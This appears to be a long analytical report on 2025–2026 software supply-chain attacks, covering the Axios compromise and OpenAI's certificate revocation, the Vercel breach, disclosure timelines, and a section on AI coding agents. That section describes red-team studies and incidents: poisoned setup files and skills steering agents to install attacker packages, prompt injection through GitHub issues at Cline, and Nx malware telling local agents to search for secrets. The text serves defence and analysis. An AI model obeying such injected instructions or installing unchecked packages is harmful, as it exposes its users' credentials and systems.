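Certificates expire after five years, but an app signed while its certificate was valid keeps working because each signature normally carries a trusted timestamp. Apple's *Developer ID* states that if a certificate is revoked, however, apps signed with it can no longer be installed or launched. This applies to every app signed with that certificate, genuine or forged.

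In August 2020, one of Apple's automated systems revoked the certificate of Charlie Monroe, an independent developer, without telling him. Many thousands of people were suddenly unable to use his apps, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020). Howard Oakley, who writes about Mac security, asked why Apple had not withdrawn the notarization of individual apps instead. Apple had promoted notarization partly as a finer control than revoking a whole certificate, according to *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer's Apps* (2020).

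### The Axios compromise

On March 31, 2026, a week after the attack on LiteLLM, attackers poisoned Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Google's analysis of the attack, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), reports that Axios's main release line is usually downloaded more than 100 million times a week. Datadog Security Labs gives a much lower figure, over 3 million, but also counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on Axios.

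The attackers had begun targeting the lead maintainer of Axios about two weeks earlier. Solar Designer (2026) posted extracts from the maintainer's account to a security mailing list. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, with what were probably fake profiles of the company's staff. They then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting, during which a message appeared saying that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which was a remote-access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a machine. The attackers used it to obtain the credentials for publishing Axios on npm.

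At 00:21 UTC on March 31, the attackers published Axios 1.14.1, which had a new dependency called plain-crypto-js. npm runs a package's install script automatically, so installing Axios was enough to start the malware. It downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux, which then contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions. Developers began reporting the problem at about 01:00, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. At 01:38 another Axios contributor alerted the community and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first upload.

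Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Datadog Security Labs found that the methods did not match TeamPCP's. So two unrelated groups poisoned widely used developer packages within eight days.

### OpenAI's signing workflow

During those three hours, a build workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on April 10, explains that the workflow had access to the certificate and notarization material for the ChatGPT desktop app, the Codex app, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser. The compromised workflow exposed the signing key, but people who used ChatGPT on a Mac had never installed the poisoned version of Axios.

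OpenAI named two misconfigurations in the workflow. It referred to one of its components by a floating tag instead of the hash of a specific commit, a saved state of the code. It also had no minimumReleaseAge, a setting that keeps an installer from using a release until it has been public for a set time. Axios 1.14.1 was removed within three hours of its release, so a minimum age of one day would have kept it out. Pinning the component to a commit might not have been enough alone, because a pinned component can still download new packages when it runs.

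OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate. It cited when the malware ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps and "other mitigating factors" that it did not describe. Malware that runs only while packages are installing cannot copy a key that arrives in a later step. But the Axios backdoor was built to stay active and wait for commands, so the order of the steps protected the key only if something stopped the backdoor, or cut it off from the network, before the key arrived. OpenAI gave no times for these events, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

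OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. If the company was wrong about the theft, someone could sign malware in its name until the certificate was revoked. Replacing it would require most users to install only one update. OpenAI hired an outside forensic firm, published new versions of all four products under a new certificate and set May 8 as the date for revoking the old one.

### The argument for revoking later

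OpenAI described the time until May 8 as a "30-day window", although only 28 days separated it from the notice. Its case for waiting has six steps:

1. By default, macOS blocks a downloaded app that lacks notarization, even if the signature is valid.
2. OpenAI had stopped new notarizations of software signed with the old certificate, and had found nothing unexpected among the earlier ones.
3. A forged app would therefore not run unless the user deliberately bypassed the block.
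4. Immediate revocation would block genuine OpenAI apps that people had not yet updated.
5. Given a few weeks, users could get the new versions through the apps' built-in updates.
6. OpenAI and its partners would watch for misuse, and would revoke the certificate earlier if they found any.

Users' protection depends mostly on the halt to notarization. Apple lets anyone in the distribution chain submit an app, so OpenAI could not have kept forgeries from being notarized just by canceling its own notarization credentials. A thief could have signed a forgery with the stolen key and submitted it from another account. Apple had to refuse everything signed with the old certificate, whoever submitted it. OpenAI wrote that it was working with Apple to ensure this, but elsewhere in the same notice it said that new notarization with the old certificate was already blocked.

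Some risk remained until May 8, even with Apple's refusal. People can bypass the block, and attackers who persuaded an experienced maintainer to install a fake update could persuade others to click past a warning. The Mac's checks also have gaps. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts claim to have found more weaknesses in Apple's Gatekeeper tool* that they do not cover app bundles built locally. Monitoring could easily miss a forgery sent to only five people, though it would probably catch one sent to thousands.

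Many of the rules that companies use to restrict which apps their employees may run can identify a developer by its Team ID, a code that Apple assigns. According to OpenAI's guidance for these companies, its Team ID stayed the same when the certificate changed. A rule based on the Team ID alone would therefore accept software signed with the old certificate as well as the new one. Only a rule that checks the certificate's fingerprint could tell them apart.

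Earlier revocation would have removed only a small part of the danger from fake apps, since criminals can make them without OpenAI's key. The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization* warns that fraudulent Mac apps are "commonly notarised". Apfelpatient, a German site about Apple products, describes MacSync Stealer, which passed Apple's scan because the notarized app contained no malicious code and downloaded it afterwards. The four-week delay was defensible, given that the key had probably never left the workflow.

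The disruption that worried OpenAI occurred on May 8. It had told users that revocation might block new downloads and first-time launches, but apps that people had been using for months also stopped working, as Apple's documentation suggests they would. In *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, a post on Apple's support forum, Matiello11 (2026) described a Mac that flagged Atlas as malware and deleted it. The Mac then did the same to an installer newly downloaded from OpenAI's website, though that installer may still have had the old signature. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, on the Apple Developer Forums, another user woke up to find Codex in the Trash and suspected a quarrel between Apple and OpenAI, until an Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice. heise online's *Alleged malware* confirmed that only old versions triggered the warning, and suggested that not everyone had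 seen the notice.

These people had genuine apps that their computers flagged as malware, and they then had to find new copies while criminals were offering fake ones. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a warning from Azerbaijan's computer emergency team, describes fake download pages that attackers published through ChatGPT's link-sharing feature, which gave the pages real chatgpt.com addresses. The download button led to another site with malware for Windows and macOS. OpenAI had advised users to update only within the app or from its official pages, which protects against this as long as people know that a chatgpt.com address doesn't prove a page is official.

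### The second exposure, in May

On May 13, five days after the revocation, OpenAI announced another incident. Malware in packages from TanStack, a set of open-source JavaScript libraries, had reached two employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers entered some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could use and stole "limited credential material" but no other information or code.

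Those repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products on several platforms. The company isolated the affected machines, ended user sessions, replaced all credentials in the repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It again replaced its certificates and gave Mac users a deadline, this time June 12.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI began introducing minimum release ages for packages and software that checks where new packages come from. The rollout was in phases and had not yet reached the two computers. OpenAI said the new settings would have prevented the download. The March attack came through the signing pipeline, and by May a developer's laptop could expose the same kind of key.

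The certificates OpenAI now had to replace evidently included the one it had introduced in April. Its April list gave ChatGPT desktop version 1.2026.051 as the earliest with the new certificate, while its May list gave version 1.2026.118 as the last with the outdated one. Someone with version 1.2026.118 who read the May list as minimum versions, as the April list had been, would have lost the app on June 12.

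OpenAI justified the second delay in almost the same words as the first, but the argument was weaker in May. In April it had a specific reason to think the malware had missed the key. In May the attackers had stolen credentials from repositories where signing certificates were stored, and OpenAI did not state whether the signing keys were among them. The argument also applies only to Macs. Keys for Windows, iOS and Android were affected too, and halting notarization, an Apple procedure, does not stop a forged Windows program. OpenAI told Windows users they did not need to do anything, without explaining what would stop such a forgery.

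It reported finding no malware signed with any of its certificates, and it had promised to bring the deadline forward if it found any. The deadline was unchanged on June 12, when Onizuka (2026), in *ChatGPT sur Mac*, reminded French readers that the app would stop working that evening without an update.

### Vercel and the secrets its customers stored

Vercel hosts websites and web applications. If the maker of the contract assistant ran its website there, it might store its database password and model provider key with Vercel as environment variables for the site to use. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive, which protects its value from being read later. Vercel calls all other variables non-sensitive, and its systems can decrypt them to plain text. The label describes how the customer stored the value, so a "non-sensitive" variable can still contain the password to a production database.

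The attack on Vercel started at Context.ai, a small company whose AI Office Suite let AI agents make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other accounts by granting OAuth tokens, which give one service access to an account at another without the password. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings appeared to have let these permissions apply to its Google Workspace, which it used for email and documents. Vercel's own bulletin does not mention these permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so a list of Vercel's contracted suppliers would not have included it.

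Trend Micro traces the intrusion to about February 2026, when Context.ai was infected with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords. Trend Micro had earlier dated its start to June 2024. Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer and shut down the product. By then the attacker had probably taken the tokens.

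According to Vercel's bulletin on the incident (Vercel, 2026), the attacker used access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through that the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and listed and decrypted customers' non-sensitive variables.

Starting April 19, Vercel published its findings and advised the customers it had identified to replace their credentials immediately. It warned that deleting a project or an account would not be enough, because the stolen credentials would still give access to systems outside Vercel. The maker of the contract assistant would have had to change its database password and cancel its key at the model provider. Until it did, the law firms' contracts would have remained exposed because of a breach of an office tool that neither the firms nor their vendor had used.

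Vercel also publishes npm packages, which an attacker could use to send users a malicious update. On April 20, Vercel reported that it had checked the packages together with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and that none was compromised.

### When "no evidence" is evidence

In both notices, OpenAI asked whether the incident had compromised its products or user data, and answered "No. We have found no evidence" that it had. The second sentence describes the result of a search, which supports the "No" only to the extent that the search would have found signs of access if there had been any.

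When a company searches its logs and finds no sign that an attacker read the data, how much that should reassure users depends on how likely the logs were to reveal it. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that an attacker read the data, and *d* the probability that the logs would reveal it if so. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the attacker read the data is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 50%, a clean search lowers the probability to about 5% when *d* is 95%, but only to about 44% when *d* is 20%. In both cases, the company can truthfully announce that it has found no evidence.

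To be of much use, the logs must record each time someone reads data, because a thief may copy it without changing anything. They must go back to the start of the intrusion and cover every system through which the attacker could have reached the data. They should also record traffic leaving the network. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has published a fictitious example of a hospital hit by ransomware. According to DataGuidance, the hospital in the example has logs that trace all data leaving the organization, including outgoing email, and can examine them to see whether patient data left.

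An intruder must not be able to alter the logs. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on data breach notification examples* notes the board's advice to copy all logs to a central server, possibly with signatures or cryptographic timestamps. The Axios malware shows why this is necessary, because after installing its backdoor, it deleted its install script and replaced the file that had started it with a clean one. United Nations University's *When trust becomes a weapon* warns that anyone who later inspects the package's folder will find nothing wrong, and recommends searching the records of outgoing connections and the build logs from March 31.

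Investigators also need to know what to look for, because an attacker who logs in with an employee's stolen token looks much like the employee. A company's first findings can therefore be incomplete even if it was careful. Vercel logged reads of environment variables and at first identified a limited group of affected customers. When it searched more of its logs using additional signs of the attack, it found a few more accounts compromised in the same incident. Context.ai had a professional investigation in March but learned of the probable token theft only in April, with the help of information from Vercel.

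Some misuse leaves no trace at the vendor. A thief who has copied a signing key can sign malware on any computer, and OpenAI's logs would not show it. But to notarize the malware, the thief has to go through Apple, which keeps the tickets on its servers. OpenAI found that it had expected every notarization made with the old certificate, which is strong evidence that nobody had notarized a forgery. It also said it had seen no malware signed in its name, but this is weaker evidence because it depends on someone having found and reported the malware.

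OpenAI did not specify which logs it had examined for access to user data in either case. Its "No" is easier to believe for March, because a workflow that signs Mac apps has no obvious need for access to conversations. Its answer for May depends more on the investigation, because the attackers had stolen working credentials and could have tried them elsewhere before OpenAI replaced them. OpenAI reported that it had found no such use.

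According to *GDPR*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, the EDPB's guidance may require a company without sufficient log data to assume, when it assesses the risk to people, that the attacker accessed their data, even if no forensic evidence proves it.

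## AI coding agents as installers and as targets

In March 2026, an editor plugin installed the poisoned LiteLLM on Callum McMahon's computer without his choosing it. Coding agents make this kind of installation routine. They also give attackers something new to tamper with, and malware on a developer's machine can try to use an agent it finds there.

### What changes when an agent runs the install

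Package managers do not check that a package is the one the developer meant. But a developer who copies an install command usually glances at it before running it, and may notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) argues that this glance has protected developers largely by accident. An agent told to set up a project finds the command in the documentation and runs it, often without asking anyone.

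On a personal laptop, the agent also has the same access as its user. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, explain why the obvious restrictions tend to fail. Requiring approval for every command works only while the developer stays attentive, and they expect, though they have not measured it, that most developers will choose "allow all" sooner or later. Banning particular commands is unreliable because agents find other ways to do the same thing. Since one person can run many agents at once, more installations happen with nobody watching.

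### Package names that do not exist

A language model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. Trying to install it normally produces a harmless error, but if an attacker has uploaded malware under that name, the developer installs the malware. This attack is called slopsquatting. According to *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the word in April 2025, in a conversation about the registries' logs of failed requests. Those logs show which nonexistent packages developers try to install, and so which names would be most useful to an attacker.

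Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the standard measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts came from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from install commands in the answers, and by asking each model which packages its code or the task required. They then checked each name against lists from PyPI and npm.

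Spracklen and colleagues found that 19.7% of the 2.23 million packages that AI models recommended did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the models invented 205,474 different names. An attacker needs names that models will invent again, so the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%.

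These rates describe recommendations, not installations. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, and most of the names came from the follow-up questions. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best commercial models had therefore barely improved in two years, though DeepSeek had caught up with them. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several AI companies' models.

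Attackers have made little use of the opportunity so far. Churilov checked the registries in November and found 25 of the 2,282 invented names registered, at least one with malware. The others could be attacks, coincidences or researchers reserving the names. The list of 104 had accidentally been public for six months with no visible effect on registrations, but the study was too small to detect less than a roughly tenfold increase.

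Neither study tested agents that can look packages up. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives some idea of how much lookup could help. Adding retrieved reference material to the prompt cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small. Bagmar and Saraf gave seven models a project that used Celery, a well-known Python package, but whose documentation didn't name it. All seven found the right name in every run, though an obscure package would have been a harder test.

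Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists is not enough. The check catches names that don't exist, which are harmless, but a package that an attacker has registered passes it.

### Setup instructions

An attacker can exploit a package name in a project's own documentation instead of waiting for a model to invent one. Bagmar and Saraf built twelve small Python projects, each with working code and a supply-chain trap in its setup files. They asked agents to install the dependencies without hinting at security. They tested nine combinations of seven models and four harnesses, the programs through which a model runs commands. They ran each combination 10 times on most traps and 30 times on some. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything, since malware can run during installation.

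| Problem in the project files | Combinations, out of nine, that caught it in at least 90% of runs |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 9 |
| Install command suggested by an error message | 9 |
| Missing or altered hyphen or dot in a name | 5 |
| Internal package server offering a false copy of a public package | 5 |
| Untrusted package server on the internet | 3 |
| Untrusted package server at a local address | 1 |
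| Untrusted server named inside the dependency list | 1 |
| Version with a published vulnerability | 0 |

The agents were good at spotting wrong package names but much worse at spotting wrong sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models saw many warnings about misspelled packages in training, whereas companies routinely use extra package servers for legitimate reasons. Results were uneven even for names. In the hyphen test, Cursor, which chose its model automatically, installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it every time.

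Detection depended on the harness as well as the model. Opus caught the untrusted local server in all 10 runs in Anthropic's Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with a server on the internet, caught all 10 cases in Copilot but none in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command and the second to Copilot's built-in security instructions. However, harnesses differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot establish which feature was responsible.

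The zero for vulnerable versions is not as bad as it looks, because the agents were installing dependencies the user had asked for. In Claude Code, Opus named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the package. A warning after installation is still useful for an ordinary flaw, since the developer can update before anyone exploits it, but it comes too late for malware.

The study's results suggest that an agent's caution depends on where an instruction comes from. All nine combinations refused a package suggested by an error message, yet most accepted an untrusted server when the project's own files named it. The study tested most kinds of trap with a single example, and it had no human comparison group, so it can't establish that agents are worse than people. Bagmar and Saraf cite similar results from Qu and colleagues. In those experiments, strong defenses stopped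 every openly malicious instruction, but 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts succeeded when the same content was in documentation that the agent reused.

### Malicious skills

In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use "skill" to mean any lasting set of instructions that an agent loads as trusted guidance. Once a developer installs a skill, it can influence everything the agent does, whereas a README file affects one project. The researchers altered skills to favor a package of the attacker's choice and counted how often that package appeared in code that agents wrote for ordinary requests.

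The tests covered five open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. With a plain recommendation in the skill, the models included the package in 1.5% to 87.5% of answers, depending on the model and the type of request. After an automated search for more effective wording, the range rose to 21% to 100%. The largest model, which was built for coding, was generally the easiest to steer. The optimized wording also weakened the defense that had worked best against misspelled setup instructions. With the plain recommendation, the models mostly corrected a misspelled package name to the real one, but with the optimized wording they used the misspelled name in 61% to 100% of answers.

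Liu and colleagues report that skill scanners and AI auditors had difficulty detecting the attack. But their main success rates come from a setting that rewarded only whether the package appeared and ignored whether the skill looked suspicious. The rates are therefore upper limits for an attacker who also has to avoid notice. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, and they only wrote code, whereas a production agent would still have to install the package.

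Developers already share instruction files much as they share packages, but without version numbers or a record of origin. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 10,008 public repositories and found that 10.1% of the agent instruction files were exact copies of files in unrelated projects. Fewer than 1% appeared to limit what the agent may do, though the automated test used to measure this was unreliable. Madatha works for a company that has built a tool for managing such files. The copying is still a problem for defenders, because a developer who copied a file will not be told if someone later finds it malicious.

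### Amazon Q and Cline

Attackers can also tamper with the agent's own software to reach developers who have already given the agent broad permissions and may never inspect its updates.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs as an extension in the VS Code editor. In July 2025 an attacker obtained a token from the extension's build configuration. The token gave more access than the build needed, and the attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the code reached customers but failed because of a syntax error. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* adds that the code was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, so the attacker evidently wanted the agent to carry out the attack.

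AWS, Amazon's cloud business, replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and told customers to remove it. The malicious code had passed through every stage of the release process, and the attacker's mistake was what kept customers safe. AWS seems to have described the incident more mildly at first. A reposted copy of its July 23 bulletin says that someone had "attempted" a change and that no end users were affected. In the July 25 version, AWS acknowledged that the code was in the release.

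Amazon Q later had an ordinary flaw with a similar effect. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 2026) warned that commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically if a user opened the project and accepted a prompt to trust it.

A second AI agent made an attack possible at Cline, which makes another coding agent. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up Claude in December 2025 to sort incoming reports on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands while reading it, so hidden instructions in a report could make Claude run an attacker's code. The sorting workflow did not hold the publishing keys, but it shared a file cache with the workflow that did, and an attacker could plant altered files in that cache.

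The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published it on February 9, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it checked afterward showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. LiteLLM also left a credential valid before the October attack, a key for an agent platform.

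On February 17 someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release was available for about eight hours. Its only change from the previous version was an added step that installed OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, on the user's computer.

Cline maintains that it delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project. The vulnerability database OSV, however, lists the release as malicious in its entry *MAL-2026-1380* (2026). OSV's label is more useful to a defender, because these users had not asked for OpenClaw, which can run commands and use whatever accounts its owner connects to it. Cline is right that the damage was small, but the attacker could have used the same token to install something much worse.

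Cline has since removed the AI workflow and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works. Cline says that letting an AI agent run commands while it reads public reports is like letting every GitHub user run them.

### The Nx compromise

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installs a week. They had gotten one of its GitHub workflows to run commands hidden in the title of a proposed code change, and used this to steal the npm publishing token. The malicious versions were available for four hours. They lacked the signed provenance of Nx's normal releases, which helped the Nx team recognize them, but npm installs packages even without provenance. The team describes the attack in *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025).

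Some developers received the malware without running an install command. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025) reports that Nx Console, the project's editor extension, installed the malicious versions automatically. In May 2026, attackers compromised Nx Console itself.

The malware used ordinary code to collect GitHub tokens, npm tokens and environment variables. It also looked for AI agents on the machine (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and instructed them to list files that might contain secrets. This let the attackers describe what they wanted in plain language, and the agents already had the user's permissions. Such a search is also harder for security software to detect because the agent may carry it out differently each time, although this means it may also fail in different ways.

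Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that about half of a sample of victims had one of these agents installed, and that the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Other attempts failed because the agent was badly configured, could not leave its working folder or searched only Nx's own files. The AI search yielded fewer than 100 valid secrets from 20,000 files, whereas the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000.

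GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) reports a similar success rate. The malware tried to use an agent on 366 systems, and only 95 of them produced the requested list. GitGuardian suggests that refusals may be a valuable, if unintended, security control. Wiz's breakdown attributes less of the failure to refusals, since many attempts failed for other reasons. The attackers also changed their instructions during the attack, and the refusal rate depended on the wording. Agents have become much more capable since then, so defenders should not count on the same technical failures happening again.

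Two days after the first attack, the attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories. The Nx team had posted warnings in the repositories that held the stolen data, but these were often in developers' personal accounts, where their employers would not see them. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organizations, and the vast majority had not known they were affected.

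### Whether agents make such attacks worse

The most direct comparison of agents with people comes from a study by Singla and colleagues, which Bagmar and Saraf cite. Among 117,062 dependency changes, agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. Agents did so about 1.5 times as often, though they may have worked on different kinds of projects. The study covers ordinary vulnerabilities, so it does not show that agents install more malware.

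People are often careless about package names. Bagmar and Saraf found the same misspelling of a popular package in more than 960 dependency lists on GitHub. They also cite research showing that developers judge packages by reputation and do not review the code. Opus sometimes checked packages more carefully than most people would for a routine installation. In some of the runs where it refused an untrusted package, it had downloaded and unpacked the package without installing it, read the code, and found the part that would send away the user's secrets.

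The difficulty is getting the agent to check before it installs. Sonnet installed the same malicious package in all ten runs, then identified the problem every time the user asked for a quick security review. Security instructions given in advance helped only with the danger they covered. Telling OpenAI's models to examine package sources raised their detection of the hidden server from 0% to 93% but had no effect on their detection of vulnerable versions. An instruction about versions, tested on Sonnet with one package, raised detection from 2 runs in 10 to all 10.

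Bagmar and Saraf therefore recommend an automatic check that runs before every installation, whatever the model decides. Their prototype examines the package's name, source and known vulnerabilities. It caught 10 of the 11 traps they tested, missing only the misleading error message, which every model had caught. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. But they designed the check with these traps in mind, so its success on them is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

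Such a check would probably have approved the poisoned LiteLLM release in March. The name was correct, the package came from PyPI, and nobody had yet reported a problem with that version. An agent that read the code might have found the malware, but reading every new release of every dependency takes more time and money than enforcing a minimum release age.

If the checks fail, isolation can limit the damage. Vyskočil and colleagues run the agent in a container without access to the developer's other files and credentials. They argue that even the key the agent uses to reach its AI provider should stay outside the container, because the LiteLLM malware searched for such keys. A poisoned package installed in the container would have little to steal unless it broke out. But the agent may also add the package to the project's dependency list, and the build pipeline would then install it where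 it could reach the publishing keys. Somebody has to review that change before it reaches the pipeline. Vyskočil and colleagues cite a study of more than 33,000 code changes proposed by agents, which found that such reviews are taking people more and more effort.

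## Disclosure lag, from compromise to a customer's warning

If a poisoned package gets past every check, the people downstream depend on someone to warn them. The disclosure lag is the time between a compromise and an affected customer's first warning. News reports often give only the hours a malicious package was online, which can be a small part of the lag.

### Seven moments and who controls the time between them

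| Moment | What happens | Who mostly controls the wait until the next moment |
|---|---|---|
| *t*₁: first intrusion | An attacker gets into a supplier's systems or accounts | The attacker, unless the supplier notices |
| *t*₂: malicious release | The poisoned version becomes available | Users and security researchers |
| *t*₃: first outside report | Someone outside the supplier raises the alarm | The registry and the supplier |
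| *t*₄: removal | The registry or supplier stops distributing the version | The vendor that used it |
| *t*₅: the vendor's finding | The vendor establishes that the attack affected it | The vendor, its investigators and its lawyers |
| *t*₆: notice | The vendor tells its customers | The customer, or the vendor if only it can complete the fix |
| *t*₇: customer made safe | What the attacker took no longer works | |

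The disclosure lag is the sum of the first five intervals:

*t*₆ − *t*₁ = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₂) + (*t*₄ − *t*₃) + (*t*₅ − *t*₄) + (*t*₆ − *t*₅)

Adding *t*₇ − *t*₆ gives the total time until the customer is safe. The moments can come in a different order. If a vendor discovers a problem before the registry removes the package, for example, the interval between the two is negative, but the sum is still correct.

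If a vendor does not publish when it discovered it was affected, outsiders can calculate the time from removal to notice, but not how much of that time the vendor spent searching and how much preparing the announcement.

The lag also depends on the starting point. Counting from the first intrusion shows how long the supplier had to stop the attack, but counting from the malicious release is fairer to whoever has to warn customers, because the attacker cannot reach them through the package until then. The comparisons below start at the release, or at the first known theft if there was no release.

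The last steps repeat for people further down the chain. If the maker of the contract assistant warns a law firm, the firm still has to work out whose contracts the attacker could have read and then write to those clients.

### LiteLLM on October 21

The attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 is unusually well documented. The times below come mainly from Wang and from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

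| Time (UTC) | Event | Time from release |
|---|---|---|
| October 10, 22:11 | The attacker, already inside, starts collecting engineers' tokens | 10 days 13 hours before |
| October 21, 10:08 | The attacker starts altering the release pipeline | 1 h 31 min before |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 goes out on PyPI | 0 |
| 11:46 | The container images follow | 7 min |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting records of the release runs | 14 min |
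| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack | 27 min |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of it | About 1 h 20 min |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version | 1 h 44 min |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes correcting the Docker tags | 2 h 41 min |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen AWS keys | About 4 h 30 min |

Machluf reported the attack within half an hour of the release, but LiteLLM learned of it nearly an hour after that, when it was not yet six in the morning at its California office. PyPI then quarantined the package within about half an hour. The Docker images stayed up for another 57 minutes because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. Container users were exposed for 2 hours and 34 minutes, 50 minutes longer than people who installed from PyPI.

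The first public warnings came from both LiteLLM and outsiders. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41, eighteen minutes after the quarantine. An operator who read it immediately had at most about two and a half hours to cancel its AWS keys before the attacker began testing stolen ones. Removing the package did not disable stolen keys, so the keys of an operator who relied on the removal alone would still have worked.

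LiteLLM posted its own notice the same day. By 20:30 it had added that it believed it knew how the attack happened. Two days later it acknowledged that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete. It left them in place as a record and linked to a corrected account.

LiteLLM's direct users received a warning less than nine hours after the release and less than eleven days after the first intrusion. There is no single time at which all of them became safe, because each had to replace its own credentials.

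### The cases compared

All dates are from 2026 except Mixpanel's, which are from 2025. "Unknown" means that the company has not published the date.

| Case | Release or first theft | Removal | Vendor's finding | Notice | Start to notice | Customer safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October | October 21 | After 1 h 44 min (PyPI) | October 21 | October 21 | Under 9 hours | Varies by customer |
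| LiteLLM, March | March 24 | After 2 h 32 min | Unknown | By March 25 | 0–1 days | Varies by customer |
| Mercor | March 24 | After 2 h 32 min | Unknown | March 31 | 7 days | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Axios | March 31 | After 2 h 54 min | Unknown | April 10 | 10 days | May 8, 28 days later |
| OpenAI, TanStack | May 11 | Not given by OpenAI | Unknown | May 13 | 2 days | June 12, 30 days later |
| Vercel | February | March, at Context.ai | Unknown | April 19 | 50–77 days | Varies by customer |
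| March victims in the August data | March 19–24 | Varies by tool | Varies | August 11–12 | 140–146 days | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Mixpanel | Found November 9 | No package involved | November 25 | November 26 | 17 days | No fix required |

Mercor's date is the day it publicly confirmed the breach, and it may have told some of its customers or contractors earlier or later. According to LiteLLM, May 11 is the day researchers at Aikido Security discovered the attack that included TanStack. OpenAI has not publicly said when the two employees' computers became infected. Vercel's range is wide because Trend Micro could date the infection at Context.ai only to February.

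In the two OpenAI cases, the date given for customers being safe is the date OpenAI planned to revoke the old certificate, because forged apps remained possible until then. The revocation after the Axios attack came 38 days after the malicious release, although CPO Magazine wrote that OpenAI revoked its certificate "upon learning" of the attack.

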